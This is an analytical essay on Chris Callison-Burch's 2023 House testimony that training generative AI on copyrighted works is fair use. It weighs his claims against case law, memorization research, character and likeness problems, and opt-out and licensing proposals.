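# Chris Callison-Burch's argument that training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use

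## The 2023 testimony and the Google Books precedent

In May 2023 Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that developers may train generative AI on copyrighted works without asking the owners. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or music from patterns learned from existing examples, most of them under copyright. His argument rests on fair use, the rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission. In his view, a system's output can infringe copyright even where its training does not.

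Courts judge fair use case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market or value. The first factor depends largely on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character compared with the original.

Callison-Burch acknowledged that he is not a lawyer. He had worked for more than twenty years on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He had been a visiting researcher at Google in 2019 and 2020 and had tried OpenAI's language models in 2021, well before the public could. At the time of the hearing, he was on sabbatical at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up.

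Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired the hearing on 17 May 2023. The House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), records five witnesses. Two defended training as fair use. Sy Damle, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins and a former general counsel of the U.S. Copyright Office, made the legal argument, while Callison-Burch explained the computer science. The other three made their living from copyright: Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists; Dan Navarro, a songwriter and voice actor; and Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer who heads the PLUS Coalition, a non-profit that helps people find out who owns a picture.

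### From a trillion words to fair use

Callison-Burch's written testimony, *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright*, begins by explaining how generative models are trained. Pre-training is the first and largest stage. For a text model, it resembles a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The software hides a word or a run of words in a document, the model predicts what was there, and the original document supplies the right answer. After each wrong prediction, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the tables of numbers the model uses to compute its next prediction. Image models are trained to restore pictures to which noise has been added. A second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular job, such as tutoring or reading mammograms, with a much smaller set of examples.

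The amount of training data matters to Callison-Burch's argument. BERT, an early Google model, was trained on about 3.3 billion words. Google's later PaLM was trained on 780 billion, and Callison-Burch put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly a trillion. Image generators were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Developers collect most of this data by crawling the web, and nearly everything on the web is under copyright, because copyright applies automatically once an author records an original work in a lasting form.

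Callison-Burch thought that leaving copyright-protected works out of training data would have severe drawbacks. Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse, made up 0.19 percent of one widely used training set. Books whose copyright had expired dated from 1927 or earlier, so a model trained on them would learn outdated facts and old prejudices. He also reported the companies' position on seeking permission, which was that there are too many authors to ask and that nobody can identify all of them.

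According to Callison-Burch, a model learns general things in pre-training, such as how language works, facts about the world, ideas and opinions, a little common sense, and what a coffee cup looks like. Copyright does not protect facts, so he argued that the copying is "non-expressive" because its purpose is to extract information, not to present the author's words to an audience. He also considered it transformative because the works serve a purpose their authors did not have in mind. He added that this fits the Constitution's stated reason for copyright, which is to promote the progress of science and the useful arts.

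The first item on his list, how to use language, fits this reasoning less well than the others. A model learns to use language from the way people phrased things, and copyright covers phrasing. Copyright protects particular sentences and not English grammar, but an argument based on that distinction needs more than the rule about facts. The argument also addresses only one fair use factor, and Callison-Burch never went through the four in order. He openly worried about artists losing work to AI, but he treated that as a problem of employment and the value of work. He left it out of his fair use analysis, where it might have fit under the fourth factor.

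### What Google did with the books

He relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case, as precedent. The federal appeals court in New York decided it in 2015. Google had scanned the collections of several libraries, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the New York Public Library, without asking the authors. Users could search the full text of the scanned books but saw only snippets of those still in copyright. The Authors Guild sued and lost. The court found that Google's purpose was highly transformative, that the display of text was limited, and that the snippets were not a significant substitute for the books. Google's profit motive did not change the result.

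The Google Books case resembles AI training in that a company copied whole works in bulk, for commercial ends and without consent, and a court ruled the copying fair use. But Callison-Burch overstated the resemblance when he wrote that Google made the books searchable "by training a model on the books". The passage he quoted from the judgment instead describes scanning, a search function and the display of snippets. A search index records which words occur in which books and sends the reader to the book, whereas a generative model writes its own text, which a reader may want instead of the book. Damle described the case more accurately at the hearing, where he cited it to show how closely courts look at the facts. He said the outcome depended mainly on Google offering a way to search inside books rather than the books themselves.

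Callison-Burch had already heard this objection a month earlier, on 19 April, in an online discussion held by the U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023). Keith Kupferschmid, chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Office there that the Google Books case "could not be more different". He argued that Google had copied books for the information in them, not to make new books, that it had put safeguards in place to protect authors, and that it had not undercut any existing market in licences for such use, whereas AI developers could already buy licences for training material. The first point is the most damaging, because it bears on the court's finding that snippets do not replace the books. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief to the federal court in Manhattan that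 is hearing the copyright suits against OpenAI, put *Authors Guild v. Google* first among the older cases it called distinguishable.

The Google Books precedent supports Callison-Burch's argument about copying, but it doesn't settle whether copying is fair use when it is used to produce more writing, so he needed the scholars to address that question.

Callison-Burch recommended four readings to members of Congress. Three argued for fair use, including OpenAI's own filing to the US patent office, and the fourth was an overview by the Congressional Research Service. From "Fair Learning", a law review article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, he took the argument that machine learning must be fair use because courts had accepted web crawling to read and index documents, and machine learning transforms its material more than indexing does. He left out a qualification that Charlesworth points out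 in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, a 2025 law review article that attacks the whole position. Lemley and Casey thought the question "tougher" where a system copies in order to learn expression, such as one trained to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande.

Callison-Burch took the idea of non-expressive use from Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, along with the practice of treating training and output as separate questions. Sag's article "Copyright Safety for Generative AI" was about to be published, and he summarized its argument at the Copyright Office session. He said that collecting training data is a classic non-expressive use, like those courts had upheld in Google Books, in the HathiTrust case about a digital library, and in a case about plagiarism-detection software. None of those systems generated new text. Sag also saw a difference between them and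 the new models, but he was concerned with memorization, because the new models were large enough to retain some works and reproduce them.

### "Compelling" on paper, "squarely" in the room

Callison-Burch was much more cautious in writing than before the subcommittee. He wrote that the courts had not settled the question and that, although he was not a lawyer, he found "a compelling argument" that training is fair use. He told the subcommittee that pre-training "squarely falls within fair use" and that precedents from the internet era had "likely" established this, though he added that the question was in litigation. Damle, the lawyer beside him, was more guarded, saying that training would "generally" qualify and that some models might well go too far.

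At the April session, Callison-Burch gave the Copyright Office three reasons to treat training as fair use: a contrary ruling would make it effectively impossible to train these systems, the learning process is transformative, and technical fixes can limit memorization. The first is a reason to want the rule, but it is little evidence that the law already contains it. In reply to Kupferschmid, he then argued that fair use should cover training as a general class rather than be decided case by case. If every developer had to win its own case, he reasoned, no company could build anything without permission from every author.

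That is not how section 107 works, and Kupferschmid, imitating Chandler Bing from *Friends*, asked whether he could be more wrong. But the mistake does explain why Callison-Burch asked Congress to write into any new AI and copyright law that training on copyrighted works is fair use, with an opt-out for creators, even though Congress would have nothing to do if training were squarely fair use already. A defence that a judge will assess years later gives little comfort to a developer about to spend heavily on a model. He also feared that a licensing requirement would shut out start-ups and leave the field to a few large corporations that already held licences. He pointed to Israel, whose justice ministry had approved most machine learning on copyrighted material, and to the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining. Damle wanted no new statute and trusted the courts to apply the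 existing one.

Another of his replies in April helped his case less. He said that copying for training is like the copying a web browser does to display a page, in that both are non-expressive and don't violate copyright. But a browser copies a page so that somebody can read it, which is a highly expressive use. That copying is harmless because the site's owner put the page there to be read.

In both April and May, Callison-Burch also raised a possible way around the dispute. Developers could have an existing model write a trillion words, which nobody would own under current rules, and train a new model only on those words. He presented this as a thought experiment and called the point at which it works "copyright escape velocity". He did not address whether a court would consider the second model free of the copyrighted works used to train the first.

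### The teenager and Taylor Swift

At the hearing, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, pressed Damle on whether a developer could download every Taylor Swift song without paying her. Damle said it could if it only trained a model and extracted unprotected facts. Callison-Burch then asked to add a comparison, which drew more answers than any other at the hearing. He said one could ask the same question about a teenage pop star learning to sing from Swift's records. The question of infringement would arise when she released an album, not while she listened, and the answer would depend on how close the album came to Swift's songs.

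Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, replied that he had once written a state bill to restrict drones over people's backyards. The drone industry had objected that a helicopter could hover there too, and he had answered that a helicopter is loud and cannot stay up all day. Similarly, he was "not real worried" about a middle school child taking over the music industry. His point about scale belongs to the fourth fair use factor, because a use that is harmless when one person does it may do a great deal of harm when a machine does it to every song.

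Issa compared AI training to students learning from textbooks, which they do freely, but only after somebody has paid for the books. When Damle explained that machines are inefficient learners and need billions of works, Issa replied that being a bad student is no reason not to pay. Callison-Burch answered that facts are free to all and that his own students look things up online without paying. He also granted that where the material comes from, and whether developers acquired it fairly, was "exactly the right question". This concession was significant because his own written testimony acknowledged that several training sets contained copyrighted books gathered without the authors' consent, and in 2025 a federal judge treated the acquisition of pirated books as a separate issue.

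Sedlik answered that the Copyright Act gives owners an exclusive right to reproduce their works, and that a developer who copies a photograph into a training set has reproduced it, whatever the model later generates. He said that this copying alone is infringement unless it is fair use on the particular facts. Damle had conceded nearly the same thing when he said that someone who photocopies library books to learn about Abraham Lincoln needs a fair use defence, even if the resulting essay is entirely original.

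The comparison with a teenager shows that learning from a work is not in itself wrong, which none of the artists at the table had disputed (Navarro said one should never litigate against inspiration). It cannot show that the copying before the learning is fair, because a teenager listening to a record makes no copy and needs no defence, while a developer makes copies and does need one. The chosen example, using a singer's songs to train a machine that makes songs, is also very nearly the case Lemley and Casey had identified as hard.

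### The photocopier and the value of expression

Five days after the hearing, a retired lawyer who had been the Copyright Office's general counsel in the late 1970s wrote to Issa and to Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. He mainly criticized Damle, but he quoted Callison-Burch's "squarely" sentence as agreement with Damle. He wrote that he had heard the same kind of certainty about photocopiers. People had said that everybody photocopied, that schools and laboratories could not manage without it, that asking thousands of scattered authors for permission was impossible, and that restrictions would put the country at a disadvantage. But when the courts looked closely, the copiers lost, both in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the appeals court in New York decided in 1994, and in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, which another appeals court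 decided in 1996. Photocopying continued under collective licences. He disclosed that he had represented the publishers in both cases.

This is a very strong answer to the argument from necessity, because the list of excuses matches what Callison-Burch and the AI companies were saying almost item by item. It is a weaker answer to the argument from non-expressive use, because Texaco's scientists copied journal articles, and the Michigan copy shop sold course packs, so that people could read them, whereas nobody reads a training set.

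Jacqueline Charlesworth, also a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, disputes the non-expressive claim directly. She cites Damle's testimony, Sag, and Lemley and Casey for the claim, but not Callison-Burch, who holds the same position. In the older technology cases, she argues, copying served a function, such as search or software compatibility, that had nothing to do with what made the works worth reading. Generative AI, in her view, copies expression for its intrinsic value and uses it to make more expression. She draws on Benjamin Sobel, who argued in 2017 that machine learning can extract value from the way authors express things as well as from the facts they report. She also denies that the model stops using the works after training. In her account, it encodes them piece by piece and relies on them whenever it generates anything. She contrasts Google Books with a 2018 case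 in which the same appeals court ruled against TVEyes, a search service for news broadcasts, because it also let users watch substantial segments of them.

The best reply comes from Sag (2026), who filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in the OpenAI litigation on 29 October 2026. In it, he dismisses as vague the assertion that language models "absorb" expressive value. He explains his reasoning in his own summary, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. He accepts that developers make literal copies at the start, but argues that any single work usually has a microscopic influence on the finished model, and that the model's output usually looks nothing like any particular work it learned from. In his view, the purpose is to learn statistical patterns, and no new audience receives the author's expression.

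Sag seems to have the stronger argument on the narrower question. Copyright covers particular works, and no single writer owns "value drawn from how writers write." Charlesworth's claim about encoding is strongest where a model has memorized a work and can reproduce it, and weaker for the much larger amount of text that leaves only a faint statistical trace. Her contrast with the older cases still holds, because none of them involved a machine whose product competes with what it copied, and an argument about purpose does not remove that difference.

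Sag's position is also more qualified than the one Callison-Burch drew from him. The brief formally supports neither side. Sag allows that using extracted information to build a direct substitute for a particular source may do harm that counts under the fourth factor, and that taking books from pirate libraries may count too, depending on the evidence. Charlesworth, like Callison-Burch, ends by looking to Congress. She suggests that an exemption as broad as the one AI companies want is a policy choice for legislators. The court in Manhattan had not yet ruled when Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on 11 November that the judge had accepted 56 outside briefs.

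Callison-Burch's last known public statement on the subject dates from 6 June 2023, when he discussed his testimony on *Generative AI and Copyright, with Chris Callison-Burch* (2023), an episode of NLP Highlights, a podcast for language-processing researchers. The episode closed with a recording of his opening statement to the subcommittee. No statement from 2024, 2025 or 2026 has been found in which he repeats or withdraws the fair use claim, so it is unclear whether he would still use the word "squarely".

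## The Harry Potter output and the line between training and copying

In October 2021, Callison-Burch gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT the first ten words of *Harry Potter*, and the model reproduced several pages of the novel. He put the output beside Amazon's preview of the book in his written testimony so that members of Congress could compare the two. The result was awkward for his argument that training is non-expressive, but he didn't play it down. He wrote that a system that reproduced a complete work would be a clear infringement.

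Researchers call this memorization, meaning that a model retains a training work closely enough to produce it or a near copy. Getting the model to do so is called extraction. Callison-Burch described memorization as a "bug" because developers want a model to learn abstractions that it can apply to new material, not to reproduce a novel. He thought it probably happened because the Harry Potter page appeared many times in GPT's training data. The remedy was to delete the duplicates, and he reported that OpenAI and Google had adopted it. He saw no need for a law requiring developers to deal with memorization, because they dislike it as much as copyright owners do.

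### What deleting duplicates achieved

Callison-Burch helped guide and write the deduplication study as one of its seven authors. Daphne Ippolito, one of its two lead authors, had been his doctoral student. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard text collections for repeated passages. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations more than 61,000 times.

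The researchers then trained three models of the same size, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-identical documents, and one on C4 without repeated runs of 50 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Each model wrote 100,000 short texts with no prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorized if it was part of a run of 50 that appeared word for word in the training data. After one pass through the data, memorized tokens made up 1.9 percent of the output from the model trained on the original C4 and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent for the other two, so deduplication cut the copying at least tenfold. It also shrank the collections by up to 19 percent, so training took less computation, and the models were generally no worse at predicting new text. This is good evidence for Callison-Burch's point about shared interests, since a developer would want to deduplicate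 training data even if copyright didn't exist.

The paper's conclusions are more tentative than the testimony's. Models trained on the cleaned data still copied more when continuing a passage that had been duplicated before the cleaning, and Lee and colleagues thought stricter cleaning might be necessary. They also did not call all memorization a fault, since people may want a model to quote a public figure accurately, for example.

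Ippolito also worked on *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Callison-Burch cited to explain what causes memorization. The researchers tested a family of models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the opening of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the data. A tenfold increase in a model's size raised the share of passages it completed by 19 percentage points. Longer openings also raised the share, from 33 percent after 50 tokens to 65 percent after 450 for the largest model.

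Those percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that at least 1 percent of the whole training data could be extracted from the largest model. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, they also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a model of similar size that was trained on them completed 40 percent.

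Callison-Burch told Congress how repetition affects memorization, but he didn't discuss the effect of model size, which is more troublesome for his argument. He also testified that larger models perform better. If they also memorize more, the interests of developers and authors only partly align, because a developer may accept some memorization to get a better model.

He also wrote, incorrectly, that Ippolito's group designed deduplication after finding out what causes memorization. The deduplication paper came first, in July 2021, three months before his Harry Potter test, and the 2022 study then measured how well deduplication had worked. For passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, it reduced memorization from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It made no difference for passages that had appeared more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suggested that this was probably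 because no practical method catches every near-duplicate. The opening of *Harry Potter* is presumably on the web in hundreds of slightly different copies, so it is the kind of text that deduplication handles worst.

### Where the 0.03 percent comes from

To show that memorization is rare, Callison-Burch wrote that "only 0.03% of a sample of images had a risk of memorization". He took the number from Sag's article, and Sag calculated it from an experiment by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They mainly studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million captioned pictures. They chose the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training data, because duplicated pictures are much more likely to be memorized, and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. Among the 175 million results, they identified copies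 of 94 training pictures using a strict numerical measure of similarity. Visual inspection raised the total to 109, or 0.03 percent of the 350,000.

So his sentence had it backwards. Every picture in the sample was chosen because it had a raised risk of memorization, and the researchers recovered 0.03 percent of them. The correction helps his argument, at least for Stable Diffusion, because an ordinary picture in its training data was presumably much less likely to be memorized than these.

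The evidence supports his argument less well for other models. When Nasr and colleagues tried the same procedure on the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data for Imagen, a larger Google model, they recovered 23, or 2.3 percent. The top 1,000 is a more extreme sample than the top 350,000, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that had no duplicates, which deduplication could not have prevented, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

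The test also deliberately counted only near-identical copies, so a new and perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not qualify. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023), dated the day before the hearing, reports extracting training pictures from newer systems, including Midjourney's. Some newer systems still produced near-copies even though their developers had removed duplicates.

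### From several pages to the whole book

An average rate is of limited use in a copyright case, where the question is whether someone copied a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) started from this point in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Mark Lemley co-wrote "Fair Learning", one of the articles Callison-Burch had recommended to Congress. The team tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

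The major exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, which had memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Starting from a few words, it produced the whole 304-page book almost verbatim, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. It had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection the books came from, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Kadrey therefore can't use the memorization of *Harry Potter* to support his own claim, and the low average wouldn't protect Meta from a claim by Rowling. Cooper and colleagues think memorization claims are badly suited to class actions for this reason.

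Their results are mixed on whether engineers can fix memorization. Newer generations of Llama typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size, which one would not expect if companies were steadily removing a bug. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 percent. Those two may not have trained on the full text, but they very probably did train on *Harry Potter*, and the comparison for that book also showed large differences, so training choices evidently matter. Callison-Burch was right that developers can reduce memorization, but too optimistic in expecting them to do it unprompted.

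Commercial systems have filters and other safeguards that open-weight models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered copyrighted text from all four commercial systems they tested. They extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from one system, but most of their attempts on other books yielded far less.

"Bug" now looks like the wrong word for memorization. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) treats it as an "inherent vice" and says it happens in all models. The post's examples are images of the *Mona Lisa* that Google's and OpenAI's systems produced on request. Users want a model to be able to draw the *Mona Lisa*, but the same ability becomes a legal problem when the picture is still under copyright.

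### Whether the model is itself a copy

Callison-Burch judged training and output separately, but memorization also raises a question about the finished model that comes between them. If Llama's parameters can yield the whole of *Harry Potter*, the file that holds them may itself be a copy, even if nobody ever asks for the text.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will look at what a model does and find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Unlike a database, which stores text directly, a model stores statistical relationships, and what it generates from them depends partly on chance. Suppose a model reproduces a poem once in a thousand tries. Nobody would say that the model already contained the other 999 texts, so it is odd to be sure that it contained the poem. The US statute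 also requires a copy to be fixed for "more than transitory duration". They conclude that where extraction might take thousands of attempts, there is probably no copy in the legal sense, even if a computer scientist would correctly call the work memorized.

Lemley and Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy but likely under current law. Lemley discloses that he used to represent AI companies in several of these suits and had no clients as of July 2026. In The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), he wondered whether a model contains a book or only a set of instructions for making one on demand.

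Callison-Burch's separation of training from output would be much weaker if the model itself counted as a copy of the book. Training would then produce a lasting copy, and a developer would need a defence for keeping it as well as for making the temporary copies used in training. Filtering the output would not be enough, because the model itself would infringe. Anyone who distributed the model would be distributing the book. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B could count as a million potentially infringing copies of *Harry Potter*. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could order the destruction of the model.

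The developer might still win on fair use. Cooper and colleagues see a strong argument that the use is transformative if a model memorizes a work but generates only new material. They think the argument is harder to make for a company that sells or gives away the model itself, because the copy is then no longer an internal step in making something else. They also draw a contrast with Google Books, where the court dismissed the worry that hackers might steal whole books from Google's database, whereas researchers have now extracted a whole book from a model. They acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a novel.

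American courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. They had generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it learned from, but that claim doesn't depend on the model having memorized any particular work. Two European courts ruled on the question in November 2025 and disagreed. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics that had appeared in its output. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the output and the memorized version inside the model were infringing. They noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

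*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to the evidence. The Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert technical testimony, while the relationship between memorization and legal copying remained unclear. Neither court was applying American law, but a court using Lemley and Cooper's test could plausibly have reached both results. Song lyrics are short and widely repeated online, and ChatGPT had produced them, whereas researchers had found that Stable Diffusion very rarely produced near-copies.

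Callison-Burch had discussed Getty's related American suit in his testimony (he once misnamed the defendant as Midjourney). He cited Sag's opinion that the generated football picture in Getty's complaint was probably not similar enough to the original photograph to infringe. That opinion is about the output and doesn't settle whether the model itself infringes.

Sag himself has never treated training and output as completely separate. He thinks memorization beyond a trivial amount endangers the claim that training is non-expressive. In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, Sag (2026) argues that companies which monitor and filter their models' output will preserve their fair use defences. If filtering helps to preserve the defence, the lawfulness of training depends in part on what the model outputs.

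### Snoopy

Callison-Burch considered memorization a smaller problem than recognisable characters. Sag had asked two image generators for Snoopy lying on a red doghouse with Christmas lights, and both produced a recognisable Snoopy. Sag found no existing picture that exactly matched any of the results, but they probably infringed anyway, because courts protect a distinctive character as well as particular drawings of it.

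This "Snoopy problem" comes from how image models learn. A model that sees thousands of different pictures captioned "Snoopy" learns what they have in common, such as the ears, the nose and the round white head, and those constant features are what the law protects in a character. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) points out that characters behave more like general concepts than like memorized pictures, since they appear in many poses and sizes. Deduplication therefore does little to solve the problem, because the pictures of Snoopy aren't duplicates. A model learns what Snoopy looks like the same way it learns what Callison-Burch's coffee cup looks like, even though Snoopy is copyrighted.

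He proposed that Congress have the Copyright Office set up a registry of protected characters, which AI companies could use to block requests or advise users about fair use. He left open whether the user or the developer would be liable for an infringing depiction of Snoopy, and thought that users with no commercial purpose might be protected under the case law on fan fiction.

A registry would help with requests that name a character, but the Copyright Office does not register characters apart from the works they appear in, so it would have to decide for the first time which ones qualify. People can also describe a picture without naming it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that the effect extends beyond characters, and mentions Sag's close imitation of *Girl with Balloon* by the street artist Banksy. Midjourney produced a very similar girl and balloon even when the request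 left out Banksy's name, so a list of names would have missed it. Sag now favours filters that would check the output instead, modelled on Content ID, the YouTube system that compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners.

Film studios sued without waiting for a registry. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same that September. Because they sued the developer, the question of responsibility that Callison-Burch had left open is now before a court.

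### Style, voice and likeness

Callison-Burch thought that imitating a person was perhaps the most serious way AI output could wrong someone, and he said outright that he agreed with the artists about it. Along with the Snoopy problem, he showed Congress a "snoop dog problem", in which Midjourney had given him convincing pictures of the rapper Snoop Dogg beside a red doghouse. He also mentioned "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI-generated song imitating Drake and The Weeknd that had spread widely on streaming services the month before.

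Copyright is poorly suited to these cases because it doesn't protect a style, a voice or a face. The right of publicity is more suitable because it lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness and other recognisable features, but as far as Callison-Burch knew, it existed only in state law. He asked Congress to consider a law against impersonation and against exploiting people's appearance for profit that would still allow parody and non-commercial fan fiction.

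Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist who, with two other artists, was suing the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, had been disturbed to see a machine imitate her drawing style. Callison-Burch called this a valid concern that might justify something like a right of publicity. But a drawing style, unlike a face, is usually shared by many people, and a right over style would limit the freedom to learn from others that his case for training relies on. He did not say how far such a right should extend.

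He also doubted that the artists' suit would succeed, partly because their complaint described image generators as collage tools that reassemble stored pictures. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their copyright claims go forward (*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, 2025).

Callison-Burch explained that developers can imitate a particular singer through fine-tuning, the second and smaller stage of training. But his fair use argument was about pre-training, where any one song is a tiny part of the data and the aim is general knowledge. Neither is true of a system fine-tuned on Drake's recordings to sound like Drake. The rule he proposed to Congress would have covered "training on copyrighted works" without distinguishing the two stages, so it could have protected the copying behind the imitations he wanted a new law to restrain.

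## The proposed payment scheme and the opt-out

Callison-Burch wanted Congress to adopt an opt-out under which developers could use a work unless its owner objected. His written testimony describes several ways to object. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl and LAION, non-profits that gather web pages and captioned pictures for anyone to use, followed these instructions voluntarily.

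Callison-Burch thought robots.txt was probably insufficient, because many owners would only decide to object after their work had been collected. He pointed to "Have I Been Trained?", a website where artists can search for their pictures in a large LAION collection. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All*, by Spawning, the company behind the site, artists who find their work there can add it to a "Do Not Train" registry. Developers' software can check pictures against the registry. Callison-Burch expected at least one such effort to become an industry standard. He also suggested that Congress have the Copyright Office run a registry of excluded works, which developers could check automatically.

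Writers had already criticised robots.txt at the U.S. Copyright Office's April session. Edward Hasbrouck of the National Writers Union said that nobody could enforce it, that the Internet Archive had stopped honouring it, and that it did nothing for work already scraped. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, added that blocking crawlers could also remove a site from search engines, and that she believed much of GPT's training text was pirated. The piracy objection is hard to answer because an author can't put a robots.txt file on a pirate's website. A registry of works would handle this better if developers' software could recognise the pirated copies.

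### A right that Congress would have to create

Under Section 107, fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". If training is fair use, copyright law gives owners no right to forbid it, and a developer who ignores an owner's objection does not infringe. Congress would therefore have to create the right to opt out.

Callison-Burch's proposal would give creators something they would not have under his own reading of the law. Sedlik, the photographer, thought the law already gave them more than that. He told the subcommittee that copyright protection is automatic, so "this can't be an opt-out and shouldn't require an opt-in." If training needs permission, every work is off limits until its owner agrees, and an opt-out would require owners to act to keep a right they already have.

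The European Union has had an opt-out in law since 2019. Its copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer). Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. Callison-Burch cited both exceptions but didn't mention that Article 4 lets owners refuse.

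Seven years later there is still no agreed form for the opt-out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, counts at least ten mechanisms that don't always agree. IPTC's advice to publishers, updated in March 2026, recommends thirteen techniques. The IAB, a committee that oversees internet standards, noted after a 2024 workshop that different crawlers interpret even robots.txt differently. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* lists the picture labels developed by IPTC and Sedlik's organisation, PLUS, among the competing systems. Sedlik had told Congress about this work, and had also complained that social media platforms strip such labels.

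The European Commission has been trying to draw up a list of signals that AI companies must respect. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice already promise to follow robots.txt, according to Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog. But Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (October 2026), a submission to the Commission, said that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect the existing tools. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs, similar to what Callison-Burch had suggested to Congress.

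How far Article 4 covers generative AI is also unsettled. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's top court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still analysed whether the Article 4 exception applies to training, but his opinion does not bind the court.

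Britain considered an opt-out, possibly through a "do not train" registry, but shelved it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that respondents to the government's consultation thought individuals and small businesses would find it impossible to opt out every copy of their work on every platform. In the United States, OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let creators exclude their work, but it had not appeared by its 2025 deadline, according to RightsTech's *OpenAI failed to deliver the opt-out tool it promised by 2025* (2025).

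Creators also need to know that a developer has used their work before they can object to it. In February 2026, Adam Schiff, who sat on the subcommittee in 2023 and is now a senator, introduced a bill on transparency about the copyrighted works in AI models, and Copyright Alliance (2026) welcomed it. On the whole, Callison-Burch identified the right mechanisms, but his prediction of a standard was too hopeful because developers gain little from agreeing on a signal for them to use less data.

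### Two cents

Three members of the subcommittee asked Callison-Burch about a payment scheme like the one in the Music Modernization Act, a 2018 law that gives streaming services a compulsory licence. Copyright owners must allow the use and are paid a regulated rate. Payment depends on the number of plays, so Taylor Swift earns more than an unknown singer.

Callison-Burch told Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, that generative AI has no equivalent of playing a song. He said it was impossible to know how much of a system's output was due to Stephen King and how much to "a random Reddit poster" who had written one paragraph. He told Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that a system does not perform anything when it produces text, because training has distilled the original works into a completely different form.

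Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked whether developers kept records of their training data and whether these would make it easy to pay creators. Callison-Burch said that keeping records was common practice. His written testimony notes that OpenAI no longer disclosed its data, so creators could not necessarily see the records. He told Ross that each author had contributed only a tiny part of a trillion words. With no plays to count, he argued, payment would have to depend on how much text each had contributed, and everyone would get a cheque for two cents. Ross objected that the music industry already handled something similar, and he replied that the numbers there were orders of magnitude smaller.

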